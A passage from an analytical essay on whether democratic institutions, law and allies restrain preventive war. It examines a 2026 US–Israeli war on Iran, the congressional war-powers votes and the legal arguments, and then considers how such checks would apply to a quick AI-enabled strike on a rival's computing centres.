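Both attackers were democracies by the usual ratings. For 2024, the last full year before the first attack, Freedom House rated both countries "free", and the Economist Intelligence Unit called both "flawed democracies". The V-Dem Institute put the United States in its top category, liberal democracy, and Israel one step lower. A defender of Schweller might reply, perhaps correctly, that checks on the American president had weakened by February 2026, but that would mean a country can lose its restraint within a year or so while still holding free elections.

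### Was it a preventive war?

American officials gave several reasons for the attack, some of which contradicted one another. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran posed an imminent threat to American bases because Israel was about to attack, and Iran would retaliate against both Israel and the United States. Trump said he thought the Iranians "were going to attack first". Both men were claiming preemption, but the Iranian attack that Rubio wanted to forestall would have been a response to an attack by Israel, America's ally. Senator Mark Warner, whom Rubio had briefed before the war, said there was no evidence that Iran was going to strike the United States first.

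Rubio also made a plainly preventive argument. He told reporters that in a year or eighteen months Iran would cross a "line of immunity", with so many missiles and drones that nobody could do anything about its weapons programmes. On his account, the United States would have faced a stronger Iran if it had waited a year, which is Levy's rough test for a preventive war.

American intelligence gave little support to the claim that Iran posed an imminent threat. In March 2025 the intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. A year later their director, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran had neither rebuilt the damaged sites nor resumed enriching uranium. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could not build missiles able to reach the United States until 2035. But Iran had about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, and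 international inspectors were no longer sure where it was. It was reasonable to worry about what Iran might later do with that stockpile, but this did not make the threat imminent.

Kelanic, of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad, doubts that Iran wanted a bomb. Its engineers had arranged their centrifuges to enrich uranium only to 60%, leaving out the last stage. She thinks this was a bargaining position meant to win sanctions relief and deter an attack. If she is right, the attackers fought to prevent a shift in power that was not coming. The war could still count as preventive, because the definition depends on what leaders expected.

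Iran's weakness is a bigger problem for classifying the war as preventive under the strict definition. Iran was not about to overtake the United States, or even Israel, and it had lost more than 70 air defence systems and radars in the June war. The attackers stood to lose the ability to bomb Iran at little risk to themselves. The United States had a similar motive in Iraq in 2003, and under Schweller's rules Iran, like Iraq, was too weak for the war to count as preventive.

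Levy's test, whether the preventive motive was the primary cause, gives a clearer answer for Israel than for the United States. Israeli leaders saw Iran's missiles and nuclear work as a threat to Israel's existence, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had wanted to attack for many years. Trump also wanted to bring down the Iranian government, had promised to help the protesters it was killing, and talked about taking Iran's oil. On 2 April he said he did not care about the enriched uranium because it was so far underground. This suggests that stopping an Iranian bomb was not the main purpose of the war.

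The new strikes also did only limited further damage to the nuclear programme, American intelligence sources told Reuters in May, because the June 2025 strikes had already wrecked much of it. Iran had stopped admitting inspectors to the bombed sites after the June strikes. The first attack therefore left the attackers knowing less about the danger and gave them a new reason to fear it, a pattern Silverstone warned about.

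### Voters in two countries

Americans did not rally behind the war. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll on 1 March, 27% approved of the strikes, 43% disapproved and 29% were unsure. In a CNN poll the next day, in which nearly everyone gave an opinion, 59% disapproved. An average of polls put opposition at 48% and support at 40% on 3 March. By 18 July opposition had risen to 58% and support had fallen to 34%.

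Part of this opposition must have been to the attack itself, or to Trump, who ordered it. Opposition had reached 48% within four days, before most Americans had felt any effect on prices, and it grew by only ten points over the next four and a half months. But party loyalty explains much of the early division. Most Republicans backed the strikes, while most Democrats and independents did not, and many Democrats would probably have opposed any war Trump started.

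Americans supported the war's aims much more than the war itself. In a CBS poll published on 22 March, 73% said it was important to end Iran's nuclear programme permanently, and 92% said it was important to finish the conflict as quickly as possible. Voters who want both could easily support a short, successful preventive war, which Trump promised when he forecast that the war would last four to six weeks.

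As the war went on, its cost mattered more to Americans, including Trump's supporters. Among Republicans polled by Politico, the share who wanted the war to continue even if it raised costs for Americans fell from 46% in May to 32% in July. The share who wanted it to continue only if it did not raise costs rose nine points to 37%, and the share who opposed it outright rose seven points to 21%. In a Washington Post-Ipsos poll that July, 68% of Americans said the war had not been worth fighting, a higher share than the newspaper's polls ever found for the Iraq War.

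These numbers fit the view that voters object to the costs of war better than the view that they object to striking first. Still, a July poll by the University of Maryland gives the moral and legal objection some support. In it, 39% thought the United States and Israel had started the war illegally under international law, while 19% thought they had acted legally. More than 40% chose neither answer, which suggests that much of the public had not thought much about whether the war was legal.

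Israeli voters gave their government no reason to hold back. In Israel Democracy Institute polls, just over half of Jewish Israelis wanted to join an American attack before it happened, and nearly all supported the operation in its first days. Israel was the only country in an international Ipsos survey where the public favoured the war. Netanyahu faced an election in 2026, and his ratings improved early in the war. As in 1981, an approaching election did not make an Israeli prime minister more cautious about a preventive attack.

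As with the Syrian reactor in 2007, distance may explain the contrast between Israel and the United States better than regime type does. Iranian missiles could reach Israeli cities, but Senator Warner said they did not threaten the United States.

Opinion in the United States also shows that a president can start a war without first persuading the public. George W. Bush spent months arguing for the invasion of Iraq and asked Congress to approve it. Most Americans thought Trump had never properly explained the aims of the war on Iran. A president who believes he needs neither a vote in Congress nor a long ground campaign has less reason to persuade anyone beforehand, and an unconvinced public then has no chance to refuse its consent.

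### Congress votes to end the war

After the first attack, Congress had an opportunity to limit a second. In June 2025 the Senate rejected, by 53 votes to 47, a resolution that would have required the president to get congressional approval for further hostilities with Iran. In early 2026 the United States built up its forces for weeks in full view of Congress, then attacked without authorisation.

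The 1973 War Powers Resolution requires a president to end unauthorised hostilities after 60 days, a period that ran out on 1 May. Trump told Congress that the deadline did not apply because the ceasefire had "terminated" hostilities, although he made clear that the war might be far from over, as PBS News reported in *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). American ships were still blockading Iranian ports at the time.

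Opponents kept forcing votes, and in June they won in both chambers. The main results were:

| Date in 2026 | Chamber | For ending the hostilities | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 June | House | 215 | 208 |
| Late June | Senate | 50 | 48 |
| 23 July | House | 214 | 208 |
| 23 July | Senate | 47 | 49 |
| 24 September | Senate | 49 | 50 |

On 3 June, the House voted to end the war, the first time either chamber had adopted such a measure since the war began (ABC News, *House delivers rebuke to Trump with vote to end Iran war*, 2026). When the Senate followed, it was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to withdraw forces from hostilities (Zengerle, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, 2026). The White House changed nothing in response and said the measure had "no significance" (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering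 rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026).

The resolution passed with two Republican senators, Mitch McConnell and Dave McCormick, absent. If both had voted with most of their party, it would have failed in a 50 to 50 tie. A third Republican, Bill Cassidy, voted for it but went back to opposing such measures after a briefing from the administration. A majority this thin can express disapproval but does little to deter a president.

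When Trump resumed the bombing in July, his administration appeared to treat it as a separate conflict with a new 60-day limit. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) calls this "salami-slicing" and points out that earlier administrations of both parties had done the same. If a president can restart the clock by pausing the fighting, the limit constrains him only in a continuous war.

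On 23 July the House and Senate voted on the war again and split. Trump would almost certainly have vetoed any measure that reached his desk, as CNBC noted in *Congress splits on war powers resolutions to force Trump to abandon Iran* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, which at that day's attendance would have meant 282 votes in the House. Opponents of the war had 214. Trump could therefore continue the war with the support of just over a third of one chamber.

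Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, argued in July that forcing the president to withdraw in the middle of the fighting would be a huge blow to American credibility. This argument became possible only once the fighting had begun on 28 February.

The September vote came less than six weeks before the midterm elections, when senators should have been especially afraid of the voters. Several Republicans in close races had begun to criticise the war. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio said that it needed to end as quickly as possible so that petrol prices could come down, but then voted against the resolution to end it. Dan Sullivan and Roger Marshall, who were also in close races, voted the same way, as ABC News reported in *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing criticism* (2026). By then the Senate had held 14 votes on the war, and only the one in June had succeeded.

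Electoral fear did influence some members. Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, which now leans Democratic, voted to end the war. But Thom Tillis, the Republican who changed sides in September, was not running again. He complained that the administration had made no effort to brief him until the week before. For Republicans who wanted to keep their seats, breaking with Trump evidently looked at least as dangerous as an unpopular war. The Knesset members in Tomz and colleagues' experiment responded to public opinion when nobody was pressing them to do otherwise, whereas American senators also had to consider a party leader.

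### Arguments about the law

Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the approval of the Security Council. The Security Council had not approved the strikes on Iran, and no Iranian attack had immediately preceded them. More than 100 international law experts signed an open letter saying that the strikes violated the Charter. Just Security adds that they were also illegal under American law, because the Constitution lets a president act alone only to repel a sudden attack or in similar emergencies.

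Charles Dunlap, a retired air force lawyer who teaches at Duke University, disagrees. In *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), he argues that the strikes were plausibly lawful under international law on any of three grounds.

One argument that the attack on Iran was lawful is that the United States and Iran were already at war. Iran had seized the American embassy in 1979, and militias it supported had killed hundreds of American troops in Iraq and attacked American forces more than 170 times between October 2023 and early 2024. If the United States was still lawfully defending itself in that conflict, it did not need a new imminent threat before each operation. The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, made a similar argument.

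This argument has some force, because a state under repeated attack surely doesn't need a new legal justification each week. But the official American statement that Dunlap relies on was about armed groups, and it applied only until hostilities ended. The June 2025 fighting had ended in a ceasefire. If a conflict lasts until there is a general peace, as Dunlap suggests, the United States could have lawfully bombed Iran at almost any time since 1979, and the law would have placed very little limit on when to go to war.

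Dunlap next argues that Iran did pose an imminent threat, if "imminent" is properly understood. He cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which a group of experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations. Most of them judged imminence by whether a state that failed to act now would be unable to defend itself effectively when the attack started, rather than only by how soon the attack would come. Dunlap thinks the situation in February 2026 met this test, because Iran's air defences were down and it was trying to buy new ones from China and Russia.

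The experts' test assumes that an attack is coming, and American intelligence had concluded that Iran had not even decided to build a nuclear weapon. Without that assumption, the test would turn almost every preventive war into a lawful preemptive one, since a declining state always has a closing window to act.

Dunlap's remaining justification for the war is the Iranian government's massacre of protesters in January 2026. One Iranian activist estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 people were killed over two nights. Dunlap concedes that states have never agreed on an explicit right to intervene in such cases without Security Council authorization. His main precedent is NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo, which most commentators considered unlawful, though some also thought it legitimate. The massacre is the strongest of his three arguments morally, but it has nothing to do with preventing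 a shift in power.

Lawyers could still argue about the attack's legality afterward because nobody with the power to stop it had treated the question as settled beforehand. The Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already removed several senior military lawyers, who might have objected. The experts listed this among the concerns in their open letter. Dunlap himself thought the government could have explained its legal reasons in more detail, which suggests that it felt little need to.

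### Allies who refused and allies who pushed

Concerns about legality had a more visible effect in Britain, which at first refused to let American aircraft use its bases for the attack. On 1 March, after Iran had begun firing at countries across the Gulf, Prime Minister Keir Starmer allowed the United States to use the bases for what he called a limited defensive purpose, destroying Iranian missiles and launchers. Spain also refused the use of its bases. France and Italy opposed the war, while Canada supported the attack.

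These refusals made the operation less convenient but didn't prevent it. The United States had aircraft carriers, long-range bombers and a nearby partner with a large air force. Britain's refusal also lasted only until Iran retaliated. By provoking that retaliation, the attack created a defensive reason to help the attacker, which makes allied refusal a less reliable restraint.

The Gulf states' cooperation mattered more, and some of them may have wanted the war. The Washington Post reported that the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, had urged Trump to attack in several phone calls, which Saudi Arabia denied. The Gulf states suffered for hosting American forces. According to Kelanic, Iran struck at least 13 countries and hit as many as 20 American installations. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Bahrain later attacked Iran themselves.

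Israel, the ally with the most influence over the United States, pushed hardest for war. Netanyahu lobbied Trump in early 2026 for a joint strike on Iran's leaders, and Israeli intelligence reportedly helped decide the matter. According to Rubio, Israel would have attacked anyway, and the United States would have faced Iranian retaliation whether or not it joined. Trump rejected that account and said he might have forced Israel's hand. The two accounts conflict over who led whom, but in both the alliance made war more likely, because an ally that is ready to attack alone can remove its partner's option of waiting.

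### The election and its aftermath

By late September the war had killed 18 American service members and wounded more than 800. It had also caused the largest disruption ever to the world's oil supply, and oil had passed $100 a barrel in July. Trump's overall approval was 37%, and 26% approved of his handling of Iran.

On 3 November the Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 6 to 9 November, 71% of Americans agreed that ending the war should be a priority for the new Congress, and 24% disagreed. Among Republicans, 51% agreed. Between presidential elections, voters in a democracy have few clearer ways to punish a government after it has launched an attack.

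It is less clear what voters were punishing. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and many voters were angry about prices in general. The war had raised those prices, so it probably made the defeat worse. But voters who minded expensive petrol might have forgiven a war that ended by Easter. The election is good evidence that Americans punish a long and costly war, but rather weak evidence that they punish preventive war as such.

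Voters' punishment also fell mostly on people other than Trump. Members of his party lost their seats, but he could not run again and remained commander-in-chief. Within days of the vote, the United States carried out new strikes on Iranian air defences while Iran was considering Qatari proposals for reviving the nuclear talks, as Ynetnews reported in *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026).

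The incoming Democratic majorities will be comfortable, but they will not be able to end the war by themselves because they will be too small to overcome a Senate filibuster, let alone a veto. Anderson argues in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War* (2026) that Democrats will have to wait for legislation the president wants badly enough to accept limits in return, and will probably need some Republican votes even then. The election came eight months after the attack, and its result will take longer still to have any effect on the fighting.

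By early December the war had settled into a blockade with occasional strikes. On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement with Iran, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). American forces had turned back more than 160 vessels by then, and Iran was insisting on seven conditions for reopening the strait. CBS News reported in its *Live Updates* of 4 December that Trump had also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes after forming a new government.

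### Did the prospect of punishment change anything?

No domestic restraint in the United States visibly delayed the attack. The build-up was public, and members of Congress, voters and foreign governments could all see that a war might be coming, so secrecy does not explain the lack of delay. Britain's refusal to let the United States use its bases was the one clear act of restraint before the attack, and the United States could work around it.

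Israel and the United States had held back in earlier years, however. Netanyahu had planned an attack more than a decade before, and until June 2025 successive American presidents had declined to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. The United States was a democracy throughout, with the same Constitution and War Powers Resolution. Two things had changed. Israel had badly weakened Iran's air defences and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had threatened to retaliate on Iran's behalf, and Americans had returned Trump to office. One case is not enough to separate the effect of a weaker target from that of a different president. But if American institutions and public opinion had been the main restraint before 2025, a weaker Iran should not have made so much difference.

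Trump could also easily ignore the threat of punishment by voters because he expected victory within six weeks and the election was eight months away. His administration apparently thought that Iran's surviving leaders would give in or that a popular uprising would replace them. It based its decision to go to war on this forecast, which was badly wrong.

Once the war had gone wrong, fear of the voters could have influenced how Trump fought it. The June agreement fits this, since it promised to reopen the strait a few months before the election. But the United States had also been using up its missiles so fast that it had reason enough to want a pause anyway. And Trump resumed the bombing in July, when the election was closer and the war was less popular than in March. The Iranian-American scholar Vali Nasr thought that Iran was escalating partly to stop Trump from playing down the conflict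 before the midterms. If he was right, Iranian leaders expected American voters to put more pressure on Trump than they did.

Public opinion is more likely to have influenced the choice to fight mainly from the air and sea than any other decision in the war. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in March, 65% of Americans expected Trump to order a large-scale ground war, and only 7% supported one. Such low support would make a president of either party hesitate, but so would the difficulty of invading a mountainous country of some 90 million people. Even here, political and military reasons both favored avoiding a ground war.

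## What law and allies can block

International law forbids most uses of force, whatever the attacker's form of government, and in 2026 British ministers took that rule seriously enough to withhold their bases for a while. But lawyers, commanders, legislators and allies can refuse to go along with a plan only if they learn of it soon enough, and an attack carried out with AI might give them very little time.

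### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the 1945 UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. There are two main exceptions. The Security Council can approve the use of force, and Article 51 lets a state defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has acted. A state that uses Article 51 must report to the Council immediately.

Read literally, Article 51 allows a state to use force in self-defence only after it has been attacked. Many governments find that unreasonable and accept force against an imminent attack. They take their test from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that such a raid was justified only if the need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming",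 and left no choice of means and no time to deliberate. The force must also be necessary, and proportionate to the threat.

A preventive war fails this test by definition, since the attacker has time to deliberate. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Preemptive and Preventive Wars* gives the usual reason for not relaxing the test: nobody can establish that a future attack is inevitable. On this view, only the Security Council may judge such distant threats. But any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, so the Council will neither approve a preventive attack on China, the rival American writers on AI usually have in mind, nor condemn one by the United States.

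Governments that want to attack early seldom defend prevention openly. They argue that the threat is imminent or that the war has already begun, as American officials did over Iran. Ashley Deeks, a former State Department lawyer, criticised one of these arguments in March 2026 at a session for congressional staff run by Brookings, a think tank. She argued that if the United States may strike first because an ally's planned attack will provoke retaliation, it may do so whenever an ally plans a war. The State Department set out its legal case eight weeks into the war, only days before the 1 May deadline for congressional approval (The Algemeiner, *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades*, 2026).

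Leaders of the strongest states also have little reason to fear an international court. The International Criminal Court can prosecute citizens of non-member states for the crime of aggression only if the Security Council refers the case. The United States, China and Russia are not members.

The UN Charter does little to constrain an American president under US law. In 1989 William Barr, then head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that the Charter does not by itself limit the president's constitutional powers. The office's advice binds the executive branch. Chris Fonzone, who ran the office from 2023 to 2025, told the Brookings session that Barr's analysis was thin for such a large question. The office nevertheless took the same position when it approved the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

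A commander can give the rule more force by insisting on it. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the head of Britain's armed forces, Michael Boyce, demanded a clear assurance that the war was lawful. The attorney general, the government's own lawyer, gave it, and Britain took part. Boyce's demand could have stopped British participation only if the attorney general had refused.

### Is disabling a data centre an attack?

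The UN Charter does not define force. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* compares a cyber operation's scale and effects with those of ordinary weapons, so an operation that does as much damage as a bomb counts as a use of force. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice ruled that only the most serious uses of force are armed attacks, so a state can suffer unlawful force without gaining the right to use force in self-defense.

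The closest precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010. It was probably the work of the United States and Israel. The Tallinn experts thought it was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. By that standard, code that burned out a rival's AI chips by overheating them would probably be a use of force, and it might well be an armed attack if it destroyed billions of dollars' worth of them.

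An operation that erases a rival's trained models but leaves the machines intact is much harder to classify, though the rival may lose more than it would in an air raid. The American government said in 2012 that cyber operations causing death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as force, which leaves it unclear whether deletion would. France and the Netherlands have been more willing to count operations with no physical effects. Subtler sabotage, such as corrupting a rival's training data, would be hard to call force on either approach, though it might still break the rules against interfering in another state's affairs.

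This uncertainty favours the attacker, which can claim that it used no force. A rival that responds with missiles will then look like the one that started the war. But the United States has a reason not to make that claim. It has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, and it has more data centres to lose than any other country. If its lawyers decided that wiping a rival's models was not a use of force, they would weaken its case for responding to the same attack on American companies.

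### What American law requires

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare and fund war, and makes the president commander-in-chief. In 1973, after years of war in Vietnam, Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) sets out the three grounds the resolution recognises for sending forces into hostilities: a declaration of war, a specific statute, or an attack on the United States or its forces. On that reading, a president needs the consent of Congress before starting any preventive war. Presidents' lawyers treat the passage as a statement of policy that does not bind the president.

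Under the War Powers Resolution, the president must consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Congress can extend the 60-day limit on unauthorised hostilities, and the president can take up to 30 more days if troops need them to withdraw safely. Under its own terms, the resolution gives the president no new authority, although people sometimes read the limit as permission to fight anyone for 60 days. The Office of Legal Counsel treats the deadline as an admission by Congress that presidents can start such operations without its approval.

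Congress also gave itself a way to end a war early. If both chambers passed a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature, the president would have to withdraw troops. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress can change people's legal duties only by passing a measure and presenting it to the president. Most lawyers think this ruling made the concurrent resolution unenforceable. The campaign group Demand Progress disagrees, and no court has ruled on the question.

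Most lawyers think a binding order from Congress to stop a war has to be a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Just Security points out that this reverses the original arrangement, in which a president needed a majority of Congress to start a war.

A resolution without the force of law may still have legal effects. Anderson argues in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026) that it undermines a claim presidents' lawyers often make, that Congress has accepted a war by not objecting. It could also make judges more willing to hear a case, though courts have never enforced the War Powers Resolution. Members who vote for it may also find other ways to act together, as opponents of the war in Yemen did in Trump's first term, when they failed to override a veto but got limits into later defence bills.

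Even the fast track for a concurrent resolution can take 36 days, since each chamber has 15 days in committee and three more to vote, not counting any time to reconcile two versions. In the case of Iran, Congress took 115 days from the first bombs to pass one.

### Neither war nor hostilities

The Office of Legal Counsel asks whether an attack that Congress has not authorised serves an important national interest, and whether its expected nature, scope and duration make it a war "in the constitutional sense". Deeks observed that the list of accepted interests has grown so long that the first question rules out few attacks. On the second, the office looks for long and substantial fighting that exposes American troops to serious risk.

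The cruise missile strikes on Syria in April 2018 passed legal review easily. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018), the United States fired 105 missiles at three sites, all landing within a few minutes of one another, in an operation that took several hours. The lawyers approved the strikes beforehand but completed the written opinion seven weeks later. The opinion relies heavily on precedent, including counts of well over 100 occasions by the middle of the twentieth century when presidents used the military without Congress's prior approval. These counts don't establish that Congress agreed presidents were entitled to do so.

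The Venezuela opinion stretched the test further, because the raid on Caracas combined bombardment with ground troops and earlier opinions had relied on the absence of one or the other. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* notes that the lawyers wrote that the president "likely could conclude" that the raid fell short of war but did not conclude this themselves, which leaves the decision to the person who wants to attack.

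Presidents have treated "hostilities" just as flexibly, because the War Powers Resolution never defines the word. The House committee that wrote the bill meant the word to include a tense confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. But in 2011, when the bombing of Libya reached the 60-day limit, the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, argued that it did not amount to hostilities because the mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were limited. In 2025 a White House official made a narrower argument for strikes on suspected drug boats. The official said that the law applied to putting American servicemembers in harm's way, and that most of the weapons were launched from drones whose operators were too far away to be in danger (Roll Call, 2025).

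The deadline does have some effect. Fonzone noted that even administrations with aggressive theories about it, as in Kosovo and Libya, tended to wind down operations soon after it passed. In 1983, when the Reagan administration seemed to deny that marines under fire in Lebanon were in hostilities, Congress passed a law declaring that they were and limiting the mission to another 18 months. Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* counts this as a rare victory for Congress. The resolution can evidently put pressure on a president during a campaign that lasts months.

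### An attack that is over in hours

Suppose a president orders AI systems to disable a rival's computing centres. The operation takes six hours, and no American soldier leaves the country. Under the White House's reasoning about drones, this would not count as hostilities, so the president would not have to report to Congress and the 60-day clock would never start. Even if the president did report, the report could arrive 42 hours after the attack had ended, when there would be no forces left for Congress to withdraw.

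Short operations are often over before the timetable has any effect. Just Security cites a review of nearly 40 reports to Congress on hostilities that presidents described as defensive or as rescues. In 30 cases, the operation had ended within a day or two, before the report was due. Most were operations such as embassy evacuations, which few members of Congress would have wanted to stop. But the timetable would be no more effective at stopping a similarly short attack that members opposed.

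The risk of escalation is the most serious obstacle to an attack under the president's own legal test. Attacking a nuclear power's most valuable technology is far more dangerous than striking Syria, and a careful lawyer could well call it a war that needs the approval of Congress. But the test depends on what the president expects to happen, and a president who believed the attack would leave the rival unable to respond would expect little escalation. The legal limit is therefore weakest when the attacker feels most superior and is most tempted to attack.

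Automation could remove the chance to consult anybody. Erskine and Miller (2026) warn in *Computer says, “war”* that automated responses to cyber attacks could in effect let a machine start a war.

Some proposed reforms would also miss this kind of attack. Patell and Guest examine a 2014 bill that would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might meet neither condition. Later bills would shorten the 60-day limit to 20 days, but that wouldn't help either.

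A more promising idea in those later bills is to cut off money automatically for any offensive hostilities that Congress has not authorised. Federal law already forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided, so the cutoff would give officers and officials a personal reason to refuse an order to attack, without another vote in Congress. The law would block a cyber attack only if it defined hostilities to include one, and it would have to get past a president's veto. If the government meant to hide its role, separate, looser rules on covert action would apply.

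### Legislatures that vote first

Since a 1994 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court, the German government has needed the approval of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to send soldiers into armed operations abroad. A 2005 law requires the government to state the mission, area, number of troops, duration and cost. The Bundestag can approve or reject the request, and can later call the troops home. If it does nothing, the soldiers stay in Germany, whereas an American operation can go ahead without any action by Congress.

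The Bundestag has not used its power over military missions to defy a government. German governments normally have a majority there, and they may also avoid asking for missions it would reject, a form of restraint that voting records would not show.

Even in Germany, the government may act first in an emergency and ask for the Bundestag's approval afterwards. In 2011 German soldiers evacuated civilians from Libya without a vote, and in 2015 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that once such an operation is over, the government must inform the Bundestag but does not need its consent. A preventive attack would not qualify as this kind of emergency, so the government would still need approval first. But the law covers armed soldiers abroad, so it might not apply to a cyber operation that an intelligence agency ran from Germany.

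In Britain, a parliamentary vote before military action is a custom that the prime minister can set aside. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against military action in Syria, and David Cameron gave up the plan. In April 2018 Theresa May joined American missile strikes on Syria without asking the Commons, which was in recess. The strikes lasted a few hours, resembled the attack that the Commons had stopped in 2013, and also went ahead without a vote in Congress.

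### How allies restrain each other

An attacker may want an ally's bases, airspace, money, intelligence or diplomatic support, and the ally can withhold any of them. In *Warring Friends* (2008), the political scientist Jeremy Pressman studies how allies tried to restrain each other in the American alliances with Israel and Britain. Pressman finds that the stronger ally can usually get its way if it is prepared to use its power, but often it isn't. Its leaders may be divided or have more pressing concerns, and the weaker ally may hide its plans. Three of six American attempts to restrain Israel succeeded, in 1973, 1977 and 1991.

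An ally can restrain a state by withholding information, as the United States did with Israel in 1991. Iraq was firing missiles at Israeli cities, and Israel wanted to hit back. The United States refused to provide the codes that would have let Israeli and American aircraft recognise each other, so an Israeli raid risked a clash with American fighters. It also sent Israel missile defences, which gave Israeli leaders an alternative to attacking. Financial pressure from an ally can work too. American financial pressure helped to end Britain's part in the Suez war.

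Weaker allies have a harder time blocking a war. In spring 1954 the Eisenhower administration considered bombing Vietnamese forces that had surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Congressional leaders would not support this unless allies, above all Britain, took part. Britain refused, and the United States did not intervene. Britain could not have stopped American bombers by itself, but its refusal mattered because of the congressional condition. Eisenhower also had doubts.

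Turkey's refusal to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory in 2003 had less effect. The United States wanted to attack from the north as well as the south, and offered Turkey billions of dollars for access. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, but 19 abstentions left the motion just short of the majority it needed. The invasion still began less than three weeks after the vote, and the American division that had been waiting to land in Turkey went to Kuwait instead.

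An ally can stop a stronger partner if it controls something the partner can't replace, or if the partner's own institutions insist on the ally's consent. An AI-enabled attack from American soil might still need foreign intelligence about the rival's networks, but otherwise allies' main leverage would be over America's supply of computing power.

### What allies hold over an AI lead

The most advanced AI chips depend on companies in a few countries. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the chips' finest patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the chips. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals the process requires. American AI companies also run some of their chips in data centres abroad, where the host government controls the site and can cut off the electricity.

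These forms of leverage take effect at very different speeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader has 100 units of computing power, 20 of them in one foreign country, and adds 8 a month, all using chips from Taiwan. Chip factories hold three months' stock of Japanese chemicals, and a chip takes three months to make. A new Dutch machine yields no chips in its first year. The table shows the share of its planned computing power that the leader would lose, assuming it installs all its new chips at home after a shutdown abroad.

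| Ally's action | Lost at once | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host country switches off data centres | 20% | 16% | 14% | 10% |
| Taiwan stops deliveries of chips | 0% | 19% | 32% | 49% |
| Japan withholds chemicals | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| The Netherlands stops selling machines | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the lead lasts six months, the Dutch and Japanese measures come too late. The Netherlands could act faster by withholding spare parts and engineers for machines already in use, but that would damage factories in Taiwan that supply the whole world. Japan tried a milder version of its measure in July 2019, when it tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers drew on their stocks, found other suppliers and kept their factories running.

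A Taiwanese embargo would hurt the leader within months, but the leader would keep the chips it already had, and those might be enough for the attack. An embargo could even make an attack more likely, because a leader cut off from new chips would expect its rivals to catch up sooner. To restrain the leader, Taiwan would need to make the embargo conditional on an attack and keep delivering chips as long as there was none. The leader would also have to believe that it would still need Taiwanese chips after winning.

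Only the host of a data centre could act as fast as the attacker. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. They acknowledge that the United States might take the chips back by force, though it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. It might also copy its models to computers at home before attacking. The host would also have to notice the attack and identify the attacker within hours, which is difficult with a cyber operation.

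Allies would also risk a lot by using their leverage. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and perhaps American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion. Japan has a defence treaty with the United States, and ASML's machines contain American parts that Washington could withhold in retaliation. A government that depends on the United States in these ways might protest against a preventive attack on China but keep shipping chips.

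The same suppliers would have even less leverage over China if it took the lead. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips there since 2022. If China took the lead despite these controls, it would have done so largely without the supplies that the allies could threaten to cut off.

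## Arguments about a government that openly holds an AI lead

No government has yet attacked another to protect a lead in AI, so the evidence on whether one would comes from models, exercises and comparisons with older weapons. Most of it concerns attacks on the leader by a country that is behind. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, for example, cites a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

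These arguments still bear on whether the leader would attack. A rival fears the leader partly because it doubts that voters, laws or allies would restrain the leader once its advantage was large enough. If that doubt is justified, the leader is dangerous whether or not the rival strikes first.

### Attacking to keep a monopoly

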